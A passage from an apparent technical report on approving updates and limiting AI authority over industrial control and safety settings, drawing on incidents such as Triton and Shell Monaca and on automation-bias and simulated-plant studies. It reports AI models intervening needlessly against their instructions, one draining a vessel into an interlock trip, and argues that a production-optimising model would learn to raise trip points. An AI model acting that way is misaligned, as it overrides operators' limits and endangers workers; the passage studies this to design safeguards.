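Someone who ticks the box therefore accepts a 45 percent chance of losing a safeguard at some point, probably without thinking of it as a decision about risk.

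Nobody can sign for every small change individually, but an engineer can approve a range of changes that the plant has assessed in advance. For example, an engineer might test an alarm's deadband at 0.1 and 0.3 bar, find no reason to expect trouble between them, and approve any value in that range for the next six months. An approval for "any update from this vendor" is not specific enough to test, because it sets no such limits.

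### Locks that enforce the signature

A signature on a form does not stop anyone from installing an update other than the one approved. One technical barrier is signed software. The vendor uses a secret key to add a digital signature to the update, and the controller checks it with a matching public key before accepting the file. This blocks files that someone has altered or that came from another source, but it still accepts a genuine vendor update that restores the wrong trip point. To enforce its own approval, the plant needs a second check, such as a system that installs only files whose fingerprints are on the plant's approved list.

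Many controllers also have a physical key switch that prevents new programs from being loaded while it is in the "run" position. A technician has to turn the key to "program" first, so neither an automatic update nor a remote session can replace the logic without someone at the cabinet. Rockwell Automation advises customers to keep the switch on its controllers in the run position. CISA (2026) and other US agencies give the same advice in an advisory updated in July after attacks on internet-connected controllers. At one American site, intruders had changed the logic to disable safety shutdown and alarm functions, according to IOActive's *Iranian-Affiliated Actors Expand PLC Targeting to Siemens and Schneider Electric* (2026).

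The key on a safety controller protects its program only if someone turns it back from the program position after a change. In the Triton attack of August 2017, intruders put malicious code into a plant's safety controller, which detected an anomaly and shut the plant down. Control Engineering's *Advice from the Triton cybersecurity incident* reports that staff had left the key in the program position and the cabinets unlocked.

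It is easy to leave the key in the program position because, as Marszal explains, many controllers run normally with it there. Turning the key back should therefore be a condition of release into service. A controller in the program position will also accept the wrong version, so the technician still has to compare the installed version with the record.

Marszal also describes a gas field with 100 controllers, some an hour's drive away. The gas there contains 10 to 20 percent hydrogen sulphide, at least a thousand times the concentration that is immediately dangerous to life. Sending someone to turn a key could be riskier than leaving the controller open to changes, and in his experience companies increasingly see it that way. They can instead restrict access with a separate network and several layers of login. At a small plant where the controller is 45 seconds' walk from the office, he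 sees a good case for always leaving the key in the run position.

### A sample record

The following record is for an invented change to the reactor's pressure alarm. The reactor normally runs at about 3 bar, the alarm is set at 8 bar, and the safe limit is 12 bar. The plant is about to switch to the feedstock from the validation example, which leaves the control-room operator only 10 minutes between the alarm and the safe limit.

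| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change | Lower the high-pressure alarm limit from 8.0 to 3.8 bar |
| Reason | Gives the control-room operator 20.5 minutes with the new feedstock |
| Exact version | Alarm configuration 32, fingerprint beginning 7c1e40b9, on control-system firmware 5.4.1. Filter (1 second), deadband (0.1 bar) and priority unchanged |
| Impact analysis | Interlock stays at 10 bar. Time from trip to safe limit falls from 10 minutes to 5; feed valve closes in 12 seconds |
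| Evidence seen | Three test pressure rises at 0.4 bar a minute; alarm sounded between 3.8 and 3.9 bar each time. Replay of 90 days of recorded pressures gave two extra alarms |
| Not tested | Number of false alarms with the new feedstock |
| Conditions | Pressure rise no faster than 0.4 bar a minute. All four shifts practise the response before release |
| Expiry | Permission to load ends on 19 January. Approval ends on 12 February unless the unit manager renews it after reviewing the alarm count |
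| Way back | Return to the old feedstock first, then reload configuration 31 |
| Permission to begin work | J. Marsh, shift supervisor, 12 January, 08:10. Alarm out of service for at most two hours; a second control-room operator watches the pressure |
| Acceptance of test evidence | P. Nowak, instrument engineer from another site, 12 January, 15:30. Qualified: two shifts have not yet practised |
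| Acceptance of remaining risk | L. Hughes, site manager, 13 January, 09:00. Accepts the unknown number of false alarms until 12 February |
| Release into service | A. Brandt, unit manager, 14 January, 10:00. Configuration 32 running, no bypasses, all four shifts have practised |

The order of the rollback steps matters. If someone responded to nuisance false alarms by reloading configuration 31 while the new feedstock was still in use, the alarm would return to 8 bar. Configuration 31 was approved, but not for use with that feedstock.

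The approval also ends if the vendor replaces firmware 5.4.1 with 5.4.2, even if nobody changes the alarm limit. The engineer can reuse much of the record, including the calculation of the 20.5 minutes, but the three test pressure rises need repeating in case the new firmware has altered the filter.

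## How reliably people catch bad changes

Four competent people can sign a complete record for a harmful update. Their signatures prove that each made a decision, but not that any of them would have noticed the fault. To notice the fault and stop the update, a reviewer needs time, information, competence, the authority to refuse, and an opinion formed independently of the system that produced or recommended the change.

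The update that lengthened the reactor's pressure filter from one second to two minutes shows why all five matter. A reviewer with ten minutes will read little beyond the release notes. Even with a whole day, a reviewer will miss the new filter if nobody supplies a comparison of the old and new settings. The comparison won't help a reviewer who doesn't know that the control-room operator has only 20 minutes to respond. An engineer who knows this may still sign if only the site manager can keep the reactor shut down. And anyone who has already read an AI assistant's summary calling the update routine may just look for reasons to agree.

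Authority is the easiest of these to settle in writing. Chemistry World reported that, after a fatal fire in 2022 at the BP-Husky refinery in Toledo, Ohio, the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board recommended a policy that clearly authorizes employees to stop work they consider unsafe. Reviewers need the same authority to stop an update they consider unsafe.

### The explosion at Shell Monaca

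In September 2026 the CSB published its report on a furnace explosion at Shell's plastics plant in Monaca, Pennsylvania. An engineer had opened the wrong valve, so this was not an update failure. But like the safeguards that failed there, a sign-off works only if people pay attention and act correctly.

The plant turns ethane into ethylene in seven furnaces. Staff had shut off Furnace 5 for cleaning by closing two motor-operated valves in series between the furnace and a tower of flammable gas. On 4 June 2025, a process control engineer who had never done the task began to reopen the line. *Inadvertent Valve Opening Led to Chem Plant Blast* (gHale, 2026) explains that one screen showed three nearly identical valves whose tags differed only in the last digit, and that the software did not ask for confirmation. The engineer opened the wrong valve. Once both valves were open, gas flowed back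 into the furnace, where the pilot flames were burning.

About 641 pounds (290 kilograms) of gas collected and ignited roughly six minutes later, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *CSB Links Furnace Explosion to Valve Error and Inadequate Safeguards* (2026). Nobody was hurt, but Shell estimated the damage at $95 million.

When the wrong valve moved at Shell, an alarm sounded. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Eleven Safeguards, One Wrong Valve, and a $95 Million Explosion at Shell* (2026), a blog's summary of the CSB report, the alarm's description was almost the same as the one for the valve that was due to open. The control-room operators were expecting that valve to open, so they acknowledged the alarm and took no other action. A reviewer who expects a harmless update can misread a warning in the same way. Shell's risk analysis had also counted on a high-methane alarm, but that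 alarm was suppressed on the day.

Shell had 11 controls that it believed would prevent the explosion. All were administrative, meaning they depended on managers and workers knowing and following company policies. The controls were far from independent, because the same gaps in staff knowledge could make several fail at once. If they had been independent and each had failed one time in ten, all 11 would have failed together once in 100 billion attempts.

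Earlier operations had not revealed the weakness either. Bureaucracy Times reports that Shell had done essentially the same operation 19 times without an accident. By the formula for testing inspection models, 19 successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate as high as 15 percent. A plant that has approved 19 updates without trouble has equally weak evidence that its reviewers reliably catch bad changes.

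CSB's *Shell Polymers Furnace Explosion and Fire* (2026) recommends that the plant find every hazard it controls only by administrative means, and adopt a safer design or an engineered control for any that could kill or seriously injure someone or cause substantial damage. Shell has since added logic that keeps the tower-side valve shut if someone has opened the furnace-side valve by mistake. The equivalent for updates is an automatic check that rejects a trip point of 20 bar regardless of who signed off on it.

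### What reviewers find when researchers plant faults

Code review is the closest well-studied task to reviewing an update, since a person reads a proposed change and decides whether to accept it. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), developers reviewed programs containing faults that the researchers had inserted. The developers were 29 professionals, according to *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices* (2026). Working from scratch, they found a median of 50 percent of the faults.

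That is much worse than the one failure in ten that HSE assumes for a well-designed alarm response. But an alarm alerts the control-room operator to a problem, while a reviewer has to find out whether there is one.

The researchers also had the developers start from a review written by ChatGPT, which listed 42 percent of the planted faults on average. The developers' final reviews still listed a median of 50 percent. According to *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), the AI reviews increased the number of minor problems people found but not the number of serious ones, and saved no time. Current models would probably find more than 42 percent of the faults, which would give developers a better starting point but might also encourage them to search even less for themselves.

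Spending more time on a change does not guarantee a better review. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners from 20 software organisations. Each participant reviewed four short Python files and had up to ten minutes per file. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of an AI tool. Participants looked at complex passages for up to 60 percent longer when they had this label, but did not read them more thoroughly, judging by how far their eyes jumped from one point to the next.

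The researchers planted faults in the files but did not measure how many the participants found. They cite earlier work linking more time spent looking at faulty code with finding more bugs, so the AI label may have helped a little. A plant that marks updates as AI-written can therefore expect slower reviews, but there is no good evidence yet that the reviews will be better.

### When the machine gives advice

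Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment, *Bias in the Loop*, in which 2,784 participants checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when the correction took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably. The result about effort suggests that a plant pushes its reviewers towards approval if approving an update takes one click but refusing it takes a written case and a meeting.

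People can also distrust a machine at the wrong moments. In a preregistered experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode an AI's advice in 30.5 percent of trials, and about two-thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. The published figures imply that the advice was right about 75 percent of the time. Participants therefore rejected roughly 39 percent of the wrong advice and 28 percent of the right advice, which is only slightly better than overriding at random. Accepting everything would have given them a better overall score. (For a safeguard, the overall score is a poor measure, because refusing a good update usually costs time and accepting a bad one may cost a life.)

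When the researchers added explanations to the display and broke the advice down by type of data, participants accepted the advice more often but did not become better at telling good advice from bad.

*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), a study of decision support for industrial tasks, cites earlier experiments that link over-reliance to harder tasks and to more elaborate explanations. A long, fluent AI-written summary of a complicated update may therefore make reviewers more likely to over-rely on it.

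The main evidence for forming an opinion before seeing an AI's suggestion is a comparison in *AI Knows Best?* (2025), which tested tutors and paid online participants on tutoring decisions. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestions made more mistakes than people who saw none. Tutors were harder to mislead overall than the online participants. But the two groups did not differ significantly when the AI gave only written reasoning, so competence did not reliably protect people from being misled.

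Hiding the AI's opinion altogether would also deprive reviewers of useful help. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a pathology experiment in which AI support improved participants' overall performance. Time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, although it appeared to make the resulting errors more serious. Both time-pressure findings are tentative because there were few cases of the bias. A plant could sensibly have the reviewer write down a provisional decision, read the AI's analysis, and then record what changed.

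### Control-room operators as the last check

If reviewers miss a harmful update, the control-room operator may be the next person who can notice it. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) tested 92 people on a simulated formaldehyde plant and analysed results from 87. Most were master's students in chemical engineering, with an average age of 25.

The researchers divided the participants into four groups. The first saw every alarm, and the second had a system that filtered out less critical alarms. The third also had its procedures on screen instead of on paper. The fourth had all this plus an AI system that detected the fault early, explained the possible consequences and listed the steps to recover. Each participant dealt with three faults. Two affected the pressure in a storage tank. The third could overheat the reactor and set off a flood of alarms, and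 participants had to keep the plant running safely for 18 minutes.

During the tank faults, participants with AI support reacted and recovered faster, and in the second fault they also avoided more of the serious consequences. In the alarm flood, AI support made no significant difference to errors or consequences. Filtering the alarms reduced errors in the flood, but the group with filtering adjusted the cooling less accurately than the group without it.

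With only 21 people in each of the last two groups, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the AI. It also tested help with genuine faults, so it provides little evidence of how people respond to wrong advice. Still, a bad update to a control system is likely to cause several faults at once, which is when the AI helped least. The CSB drew a similar lesson from the Toledo fire, listing alarm floods among the stressful situations that need proper safeguards.

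### Whether plant engineers would do better

Many experiments on automation bias use people with no stake in the result, whereas an engineer who works beside a reactor has good reason to take a review seriously. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who earn more by finishing quickly. All four studies that found no bias used experts on tasks suited to their field, and three others with experts and realistic work found only weak evidence of it.

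Laboratory studies can also set far tighter time limits than a plant would for approving firmware. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) gave people from the US Military Academy and the general public seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft.

The experiments are also easier than real reviews because bad advice is common in them. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) tested 35 physicians and other advanced clinicians with simulated AI advice that was wrong a quarter of the time. The researchers chose that rate partly to get enough errors to study. If 2 percent of updates are harmful and a plant installs 20 a year, its reviewer will see a harmful one about once every two and a half years. Someone who has approved 50 good updates in a row will presumably check the next one less carefully.

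Only the two code-review experiments gave working professionals a task much like change review, and both used ordinary software. The clinicians were also professionals, but they were making urgent medical decisions. No published experiment appears to have measured how many harmful updates plant engineers catch, so any figure for their catch rate is an assumption.

### The arithmetic of review load

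Assume that a plant receives 20 updates a year, that 2 percent of them would harm a safeguard, and that its reviewers catch 80 percent of the harmful ones. The number that slip through is:

20 × 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.08 per year

That is one every 12.5 years. Now suppose that the vendors release updates more often and the plant receives 200 a year. If it can spare 400 hours a year for reviews, the time for each falls from 20 hours to two. Assume that the reviewers now catch only half of the harmful updates, the same share as the developers in the code-review experiment.

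| Updates a year | Harmful updates a year | Share caught | Harmful updates that slip through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.4 | 80% | One every 12.5 years |
| 200 | 4 | 80% | One every 15 months |
| 200 | 4 | 50% | Two a year |

All the inputs in the table are invented, but it shows how much each one matters. The plant now lets through 25 times as many harmful updates. With ten times as many updates to review, reviewers would miss ten times as many harmful ones even if they caught the same share as before. Poorer reviews multiply that by another 2.5.

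If an annual test finds every fault, each bad update that reviewers miss weakens a safeguard for six months on average. A plant where reviewers miss two a year will have an average of one weakened safeguard at any time, while a plant where they miss one every 12.5 years will have one about 4 percent of the time.

Combining updates into larger packages reduces the risk only if it saves enough paperwork to give reviewers more time to examine each change. A package of ten has an 18 percent chance of containing at least one harmful change, and the reviewer still has to find it among the other nine.

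### Why a second signature may add little

A common response to missed faults is to require another signature. If the first reviewer misses 20 percent of harmful updates and a second, working independently, also misses 20 percent, both will miss 4 percent. At a site with 20 updates a year, 2 percent of them harmful, a harmful update would be approved on average once every 62.5 years instead of every 12.5.

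But suppose that the second reviewer trusts the first, and properly examines only one update in ten. The two together now miss:

0.20 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.184

Together, the two reviewers miss 18.4 percent of harmful updates, so one gets through every 13.6 years. The second signature lengthens that interval by only about a year. If the first reviewer also relaxes because someone else will check, and starts to miss 30 percent, one gets through every nine years, and the plant would be safer with a single careful signer.

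The ChatGPT experiment suggests this is a real problem. If the AI review found 42 percent of the faults and the developers had independently found 50 percent, their combined reviews should have contained about 71 percent, but they contained only 50 percent. This comparison is rough because it mixes an average with a median. The developers seem to have searched less themselves because they started from someone else's review.

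Two diligent reviewers can also miss the same fault if they read the same test report. If the technician tested the reactor's alarm only with a steady signal, neither reviewer will learn from the report that the alarm now responds two minutes late. A second review is more useful if the second person works from different evidence, for example by running a test with rising pressure while the first compares the settings. Each should record a decision before seeing the other's.

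### Green's case against oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people cannot reliably do the oversight these policies ask of them. He argues that the policies also make flawed systems look safe enough to adopt, and shift the blame for errors from those who chose the system to the person who was supposed to catch them. Green wants institutions to produce evidence that a proposed form of oversight works before they adopt the system.

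*Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?* (Hindi, 2025) describes government overseers, who may have to judge a stream of individual cases, as often "on a tight schedule". A plant that reviews 20 updates a year can give each one far more attention.

The argument about legitimacy applies better here. According to Bureaucracy Times, Shell's hazard-analysis team had decided that engineered controls would be "grossly disproportional to the risk reduction". That judgement is easier to reach when 11 other safeguards are already on the list. Similarly, a company might accept an inspection model that changes every week only because an engineer will approve each new version. The engineer is then on record as having approved any bad version that gets through.

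In the load calculation, 20 updates a year with no review would bring 0.4 harmful ones into service, while 200 with review would bring in two. If a plant accepts the faster schedule because it has been promised human approval, it ends up with five times as many harmful updates as it would have had on the slower schedule with no reviewer.

Green's argument shows that a plant should decide whether to accept a system, and how often to update it, without assuming that the reviewers will catch whatever is wrong. It does not show that plants should drop approvals. On the faster schedule, the same overworked reviewers still stop two harmful updates a year from going into service.

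### Fewer reviews and tests of the reviewers

One reply to Green is to give people a job they can do, such as declining updates the plant does not need. Turning down 180 of the 200 would bring the rate back to one missed harmful update every 12.5 years, if the remaining 20 were no riskier than the rest. But some updates repair security holes, so a plant cannot refuse every inconvenient update.

It could also use a short impact analysis to select 20 updates for full review. Suppose this screening wrongly clears one harmful update in ten, and the full reviews catch 80 percent of the other harmful updates. About 1.1 harmful updates would get through each year, compared with two when reviewers spread their time evenly. The gain is modest, but nearly four of the 20 updates reviewed each year would be harmful, and seeing them that often should keep reviewers alert.

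Someone other than the reviewer should assemble the evidence for the sign-off record beforehand, so that the reviewer doesn't spend time collecting it. The reviewer should see this evidence before any recommendation from the vendor or an AI tool.

Another reply is to measure how many harmful updates reviewers catch, which answers Green's demand for evidence. Real updates provide very little of that evidence. If 2 percent are harmful and a reviewer catches 80 percent of those, a year of 20 updates has a 72 percent chance of passing without a justified refusal, and a careless reviewer's record would look the same. With 200 updates the chance falls to 4 percent, so a reviewer who approves 200 in a row is probably either missing faults or receiving fewer harmful updates than the plant assumed.

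Seeding errors is a faster way to measure how many bad changes reviewers catch. As in the code-review experiment, a colleague deliberately prepares a harmful change, such as the two-minute filter, and puts it among the genuine updates for review. If reviewers catch 24 of 30 such changes, the estimated catch rate is 80 percent, with a 95 percent range from about 60 to 90 percent. Seeding also makes bad changes more common, which gives reviewers a reason to keep looking.

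Someone could install a seeded change by accident, so it should exist only on a test system, and the live controller should be set to reject its fingerprint. Thirty seeded changes a year would more than double the work at a plant with 20 genuine updates, so a small plant would have to spread them over several years or share results with other sites. The estimate also depends on which errors are seeded, since reviewers who catch every wrong trip point may still miss an inspection model that has stopped recognising cold shuts.

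The EU's draft Annex 22 would require medicines manufacturers to do some monitoring of this kind. According to ECA's *What is "Human-in-the-Loop"?*, when a model informs a person's decision, the description of the model's intended use should include that person's responsibilities. The manufacturer should monitor the person's training and consistent performance, as it would for any other manual process, and keep records. Someone may have to review or test every output, depending on how critical the process is and how well the manufacturer has tested the model.

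These provisions concern people who use a model's output, but a plant could also apply them to the engineers who approve the model's updates. The draft's reference to consistent performance is especially useful because a reviewer who does well on Monday morning may do badly by the tenth update of the week. The plant could detect this by seeding bad changes at different times. If the catch rate falls towards 50 percent when the queue is long, the plant should limit how many updates each reviewer handles in a week and let the rest wait.

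## How much authority an AI system may have over control and safety settings

Even if reviewers miss some harmful changes, a plant can limit the damage by restricting what an AI system may alter without human approval. A model that can write to the safety controller can remove a safeguard on its own, while one that only displays recommendations can cause an accident only if it misleads someone.

### Four levels of authority

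An AI system can advise people, propose an action for approval, act within fixed limits, or change the limits. In the reactor, the alarm sounds at 8 bar, the interlock trips at 10 bar and the safe limit is 12 bar. The four levels might look like this:

| Authority | Example at the reactor | Protection left if the AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Advising | Tells the control-room operator that the cooling is probably failing | The operator's judgement, the alarm, the interlock |
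| Proposing | Prepares a command to cut the feed by 20 percent and waits for approval | The operator's approval, the alarm, the interlock |
| Acting within fixed limits | Adjusts the feed by itself between 60 and 100 percent of the normal rate | The feed limits, the alarm, the interlock |
| Changing the limits | Raises the interlock's trip point | Whatever the AI has left in place |

A plant has to classify a system by what it does, because product names can mislead. A vendor may sell alarm grouping as advice, but if the software hides one alarm out of five, it has acted without giving anyone a chance to disagree.

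*ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for judging AI recommendations in industrial plants. Its three levels of AI authority closely match the first three here, and none allows the AI to change its own limits. The AI's authority can shrink during an incident, for example if the sensor data become unreliable, but a model output stating that a broader action is needed is not grounds for expanding it.

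### Why the trip point is different

Suppose that an AI system controls the reactor's feed and does it badly, so that the pressure rises dangerously once a year instead of once in ten years. If the alarm response still fails 1 time in 10 and the interlock 1 time in 100, the accident rate, leaving out the relief valve, is:

1 per year × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 per year

That is one accident in 1,000 years, ten times the original rate. It is a serious deterioration, but the plant can estimate it before installing the system and decide whether to accept it. Now suppose that the AI can also move the trip point and sets it above 12 bar. The interlock no longer protects the vessel, and the rate becomes:

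1 per year × 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 per year

The two mistakes are also likely to occur together. If the model overestimates how much pressure the vessel can tolerate, it will both let the pressure rise and raise the trip point. The interlock then fails from the same cause as the event it should stop, which layer of protection analysis does not allow.

Operating experience will also tend to favour a higher trip point. The interlock is needed only when both ordinary control and the alarm response fail, which in the original reactor happens once in 100 years. If a faulty sensor also trips it once a year, there will be about 100 needless shutdowns for every useful one. A model that learns to keep production running will therefore get better results by raising the trip point, probably for decades.

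Fixed limits also make approval possible. An engineer can't predict every feed adjustment a model will make, but can check that the reactor stays safe at 60 percent, at 100 percent and during the fastest move between them. If the model can change that range, the engineer no longer knows which conditions to check.

An AI system might detect that a new feedstock makes the pressure climb twice as fast, months before anyone reviews the interlock. That is a good reason to let it propose a lower trip point, but it does little to justify letting the AI make the change itself, because a trip point rarely has to change within the hour. If the reactor is in danger today, the AI can cut the feed within its limits or ask the control-room operator to shut the reactor down.

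The cautious direction for a limit is not always obvious, which weakens the case for letting the AI change limits only in that direction. If the trip point falls below 8 bar, the reactor shuts down before the alarm gives anyone a chance to respond, and every shutdown leads to a restart, which has its own hazards. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) describes a simulated reactor whose first high-pressure interlock deliberately keeps the feed flowing because the incoming feed absorbs heat. Cutting the feed at that point would look cautious but would remove some of the cooling.

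### The advice from CISA and its partners

CISA and ASD's ACSC write that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial control. Their reason is that these models can invent a plausible reading or answer, and people who rely on it may then run equipment in an unsafe condition.

For AI that only makes recommendations, the agencies suggest using the plant's existing change management process. If a model recommends a new alarm limit, the recommendation becomes a change request and goes through the same impact analysis and sign-off as an engineer's request. This is easy to adopt because it needs no new procedure, but it adds to the reviewers' workload.

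The agencies are more cautious about AI that directly influences control, because a problem can escalate before control-room operators notice it. Where AI updates control logic, they want a person to have to intervene under certain conditions, which could be a safety threshold, a reading from another sensor or a change in the plant's state. In the reactor, for instance, a model might retune the pressure controller on its own until the pressure reaches 6 bar, two sensors disagree, or the plant begins a startup. If the pressure is rising by 0.2 bar a minute, stopping the model at 6 bar gives the operator ten minutes before the alarm.

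The agencies tell plants to "limit" active control by AI without a human in the loop, but do not ban it. Their strongest wording, which is about language models, does not cover the small predictive models in controllers, which are the closest to an interlock.

A plant can enforce the advisory level through its network design. CISA and ASD's ACSC prefer designs that send plant data out to the AI system without giving it a standing connection back in. They also want the AI's actions logged under its own identity, which avoids the problem that Olympic's shared login caused.

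### Protection that the AI cannot alter

The most important technical barrier is a safety instrumented system that the AI cannot write to. In OperAItor's simulated plant, the ordinary controller requests each command, the AI may modify it, and the interlocks then override the result if necessary before it reaches the equipment. The AI cannot change a trip threshold or bypass an interlock. The interlocks also use the true state of the process, so a sensor fault that affects the AI does not affect them.

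The AI's behaviour still affects safety when the interlock is separate. An interlock that works 99 times in 100 will miss about ten times as many dangerous pressure rises if the AI causes ten times as many. The refinery whose clogged filter kept tripping its heater needed a better interlock for the same reason. A plant that gives an AI system control of the feed should therefore count how often the interlock acts and recalculate the risk if the number rises.

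A trusted fallback controller is meant to take over before the interlock has to act. Misra and colleagues trace the idea to Simplex architectures, in which a trusted module lets an advanced, hard-to-verify controller run only as long as the module can keep the system safe. If that is in doubt, the module switches to a simpler, verified controller. The advanced controller can be a black box because the safety argument does not depend on how it works.

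The handover has to happen while the fallback controller can still recover. Suppose the reactor's fallback controller needs five minutes to stop a pressure rise. If the pressure is climbing at 0.2 bar a minute, it will rise another 1 bar in that time, so the handover must come by 7 bar to avoid the alarm at 8 bar. With the new feedstock, the pressure climbs at 0.4 bar a minute and rises another 2 bar, so the handover must come by 6 bar. The AI must therefore not be able to set the handover point, and a change of feedstock should trigger a review of it.

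CISA and ASD's ACSC want a failsafe that returns the process to conventional automation or manual control. Manual control is the weaker choice because, as the agencies warn, people who rely on AI may lose the skill to run the plant without it. An automatic fallback may also go unused for years, so it needs regular tests.

ADMITBench puts each proposed action through five gates. They check, in order, whether the record of the proposal is complete, whether valid evidence supports the action, whether the action addresses the hazard, whether the AI has the authority and has followed the procedure, and whether the predicted physical effects are acceptable. An action that fails any gate gets no score, however useful it looks. The plant's rules set how far ahead the physical effects must be predicted, so the AI cannot hide a delayed effect by choosing a shorter forecast.

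Scoring without gates would let high scores in some categories make up for a failure in another. For actions that pass all the gates, Misra and colleagues combine scores for evidence, hazard, admissibility, consequences and usefulness with weights of 0.15, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.20. Without the gates, an unauthorized action that scored zero for admissibility but had perfect marks on everything else would score 0.80 and rank above a permitted action with 0.75 in every category.

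In one test case, D03, the AI does not have the authority to make an adjustment to a distillation column, and the correct response is to pass the decision to someone who does. Misra and colleagues also count "verify" and "hold" as valid actions, so a model is not penalised for declining to act on poor evidence.

ADMITBench shows how to write such checks down but has not yet shown that they make plants safer. The August 2026 release covers two simulated settings, both from the same project, and reports no results for any AI model. The gates also depend on plant rules that people enter, so if a rule gives the wrong safe pressure, the software will apply that value every time.

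### Two tests on simulated chemical plants

Vyas and Mercangöz tested gates of this kind on a simulated acetone plant with eight control loops, 22 alarms and 11 interlocks. Language models could change targets within set ranges, adjust production, start standby pumps, and request a few auxiliary operations such as emergency cooling. The researchers ran 20 scenarios with one to three faults each. Without AI, 18 ended in a plant stop.

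The study compared five ways of checking the AI's proposals: a check only that the command was valid, review by a second call to the same model, simulation of the consequences, the first four ADMITBench gates, and all five gates. The table gives the number of plant stops in 20 scenarios. The model could decide again every five minutes in the first row, but in the other rows it decided only after certain new events.

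| Model | No further check | AI review | Simulation | Four gates | Five gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

Every combination did better than no AI. The gates helped the weakest model most, though this may be partly because the required paperwork helped it produce a usable command. Review by the same model did not protect reliably and sometimes coincided with more stops. Differences of one or two stops mean little, because the researchers ran each combination only once per scenario.

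A plant stop here usually means that an interlock worked as intended, so the table measures saved production and provides little information about accidents. It also shows that AI can make a fault worse. In one scenario a drum was leaking, and an unchecked model lowered the drum's target level, which drained it faster. The plant stopped about 13 minutes after the leak began, compared with about 36 minutes with no AI. The interlock still worked because the model had no access to it.

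In a separate test, a program submitted deliberately unacceptable proposals in 20 cases, and the gates blocked 12. Four of these were attempts to bypass a protective function. Vyas and Mercangöz present this as an illustration of the mechanism and not as an estimate of how safe it is. (Both also worked on ADMITBench, so neither test is independent.)

The simulation used an exact copy of the plant to predict consequences and paused while the models worked, advantages that a real plant would not offer. With Mistral 7B, a decision checked by simulation averaged 6 minutes and 45 seconds. After one pump failed, monitoring took about two minutes to confirm the fault, and the plant would have stopped within seven minutes. In real time, the answer would often have come too late. All four models are small, and stronger ones may choose better actions, but they would still need to answer in time.

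OperAItor compared AI only with doing nothing, and in several scenarios the remedy was to start a standby pump, which ordinary logic can do. *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (Alhazmi, 2026) made the tougher comparison on the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulation of a chemical plant. The AI could change nine targets within bounds, switch on control loops engineers had already designed, run four approved procedures, shut the plant down or do nothing. It could not move a valve directly. A validator checked each action against fixed limits and, for changes to targets and control loops, also simulated the next six hours.

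There were 13 scenarios, each run with three patterns of measurement noise, making 39 runs per system. In 15 of these runs, the plant would have recovered by itself and the right response was to leave it alone.

| System in charge | Interlock trips in 39 runs | Needless interventions in 15 runs | Average production (m³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic control only | 15 | 0 | 754 |
| Full conventional control | 0 | 0 | 1,123 |
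| Script with nine rules | 0 | 4 | 961 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high effort | 0 | 9 | 999 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, low effort | 1 | 7 | 987 |
| GLM-5.2 | 2 | 12 | 1,001 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0 | 12 | 1,058 |

The AI systems tripped the plant in only 3 of 156 runs. Full conventional control never tripped it, produced more, and made no needless interventions. The AI systems could also switch on parts of that conventional control, so some of their success was due to the engineers who designed those parts. They were better than the script at identifying the cause of a fault, which would be useful in an adviser.

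The models intervened in 40 of the 60 runs that needed no action, even though their instructions called for restraint and they had an exact forecast of what would happen if they did nothing. One of these interventions tripped the plant. GLM-5.2 took five actions over several hours that together drained a vessel until an interlock shut the process down 16.5 hours into the run.

In all three trips, every action that took effect had passed the validator. (The paper is inconsistent about whether the validator also rejected two proposals in one of these runs.) The validator checked each action separately and only six hours ahead, so it missed the combined effect of several actions over a longer period. For Claude Sonnet 5 at high effort, removing the validator did not change the number of trips. If an AI acts repeatedly, the plant therefore has to limit the cumulative effect of its actions as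 well as each single action.

Alhazmi recommends a hard gate that blocks the AI whenever the plant would stay within its limits without help. In a small pilot with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, however, a cautious gate reduced the time the AI ran the plant without handing over to a person from 100 percent to 41 percent. That may be a worthwhile tradeoff for a safeguard, provided the person has time to take over.

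### Assistants that can load their own programs

An interlock's trip point is a number in a program, so an assistant that can write and load programs may be able to change that limit, even if its vendor calls it an engineering tool. *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (Kersting and Benndorf, 2026) describes a programming assistant for industrial controllers with four levels of access: discussing the plant, writing code, compiling it, and loading it into the controller. The engineer starts each step and must explicitly confirm the loading step.

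The researchers demonstrated the assistant on a machine that sorts coloured metal discs. The assistant had the plant's signal names and existing programs, but the researchers still had to specify where the discs were stored and which way the belt moved, because the signal list did not include this. An assistant working on a reactor could similarly have the name of every pressure sensor but lack information about which side of a valve each one is on.

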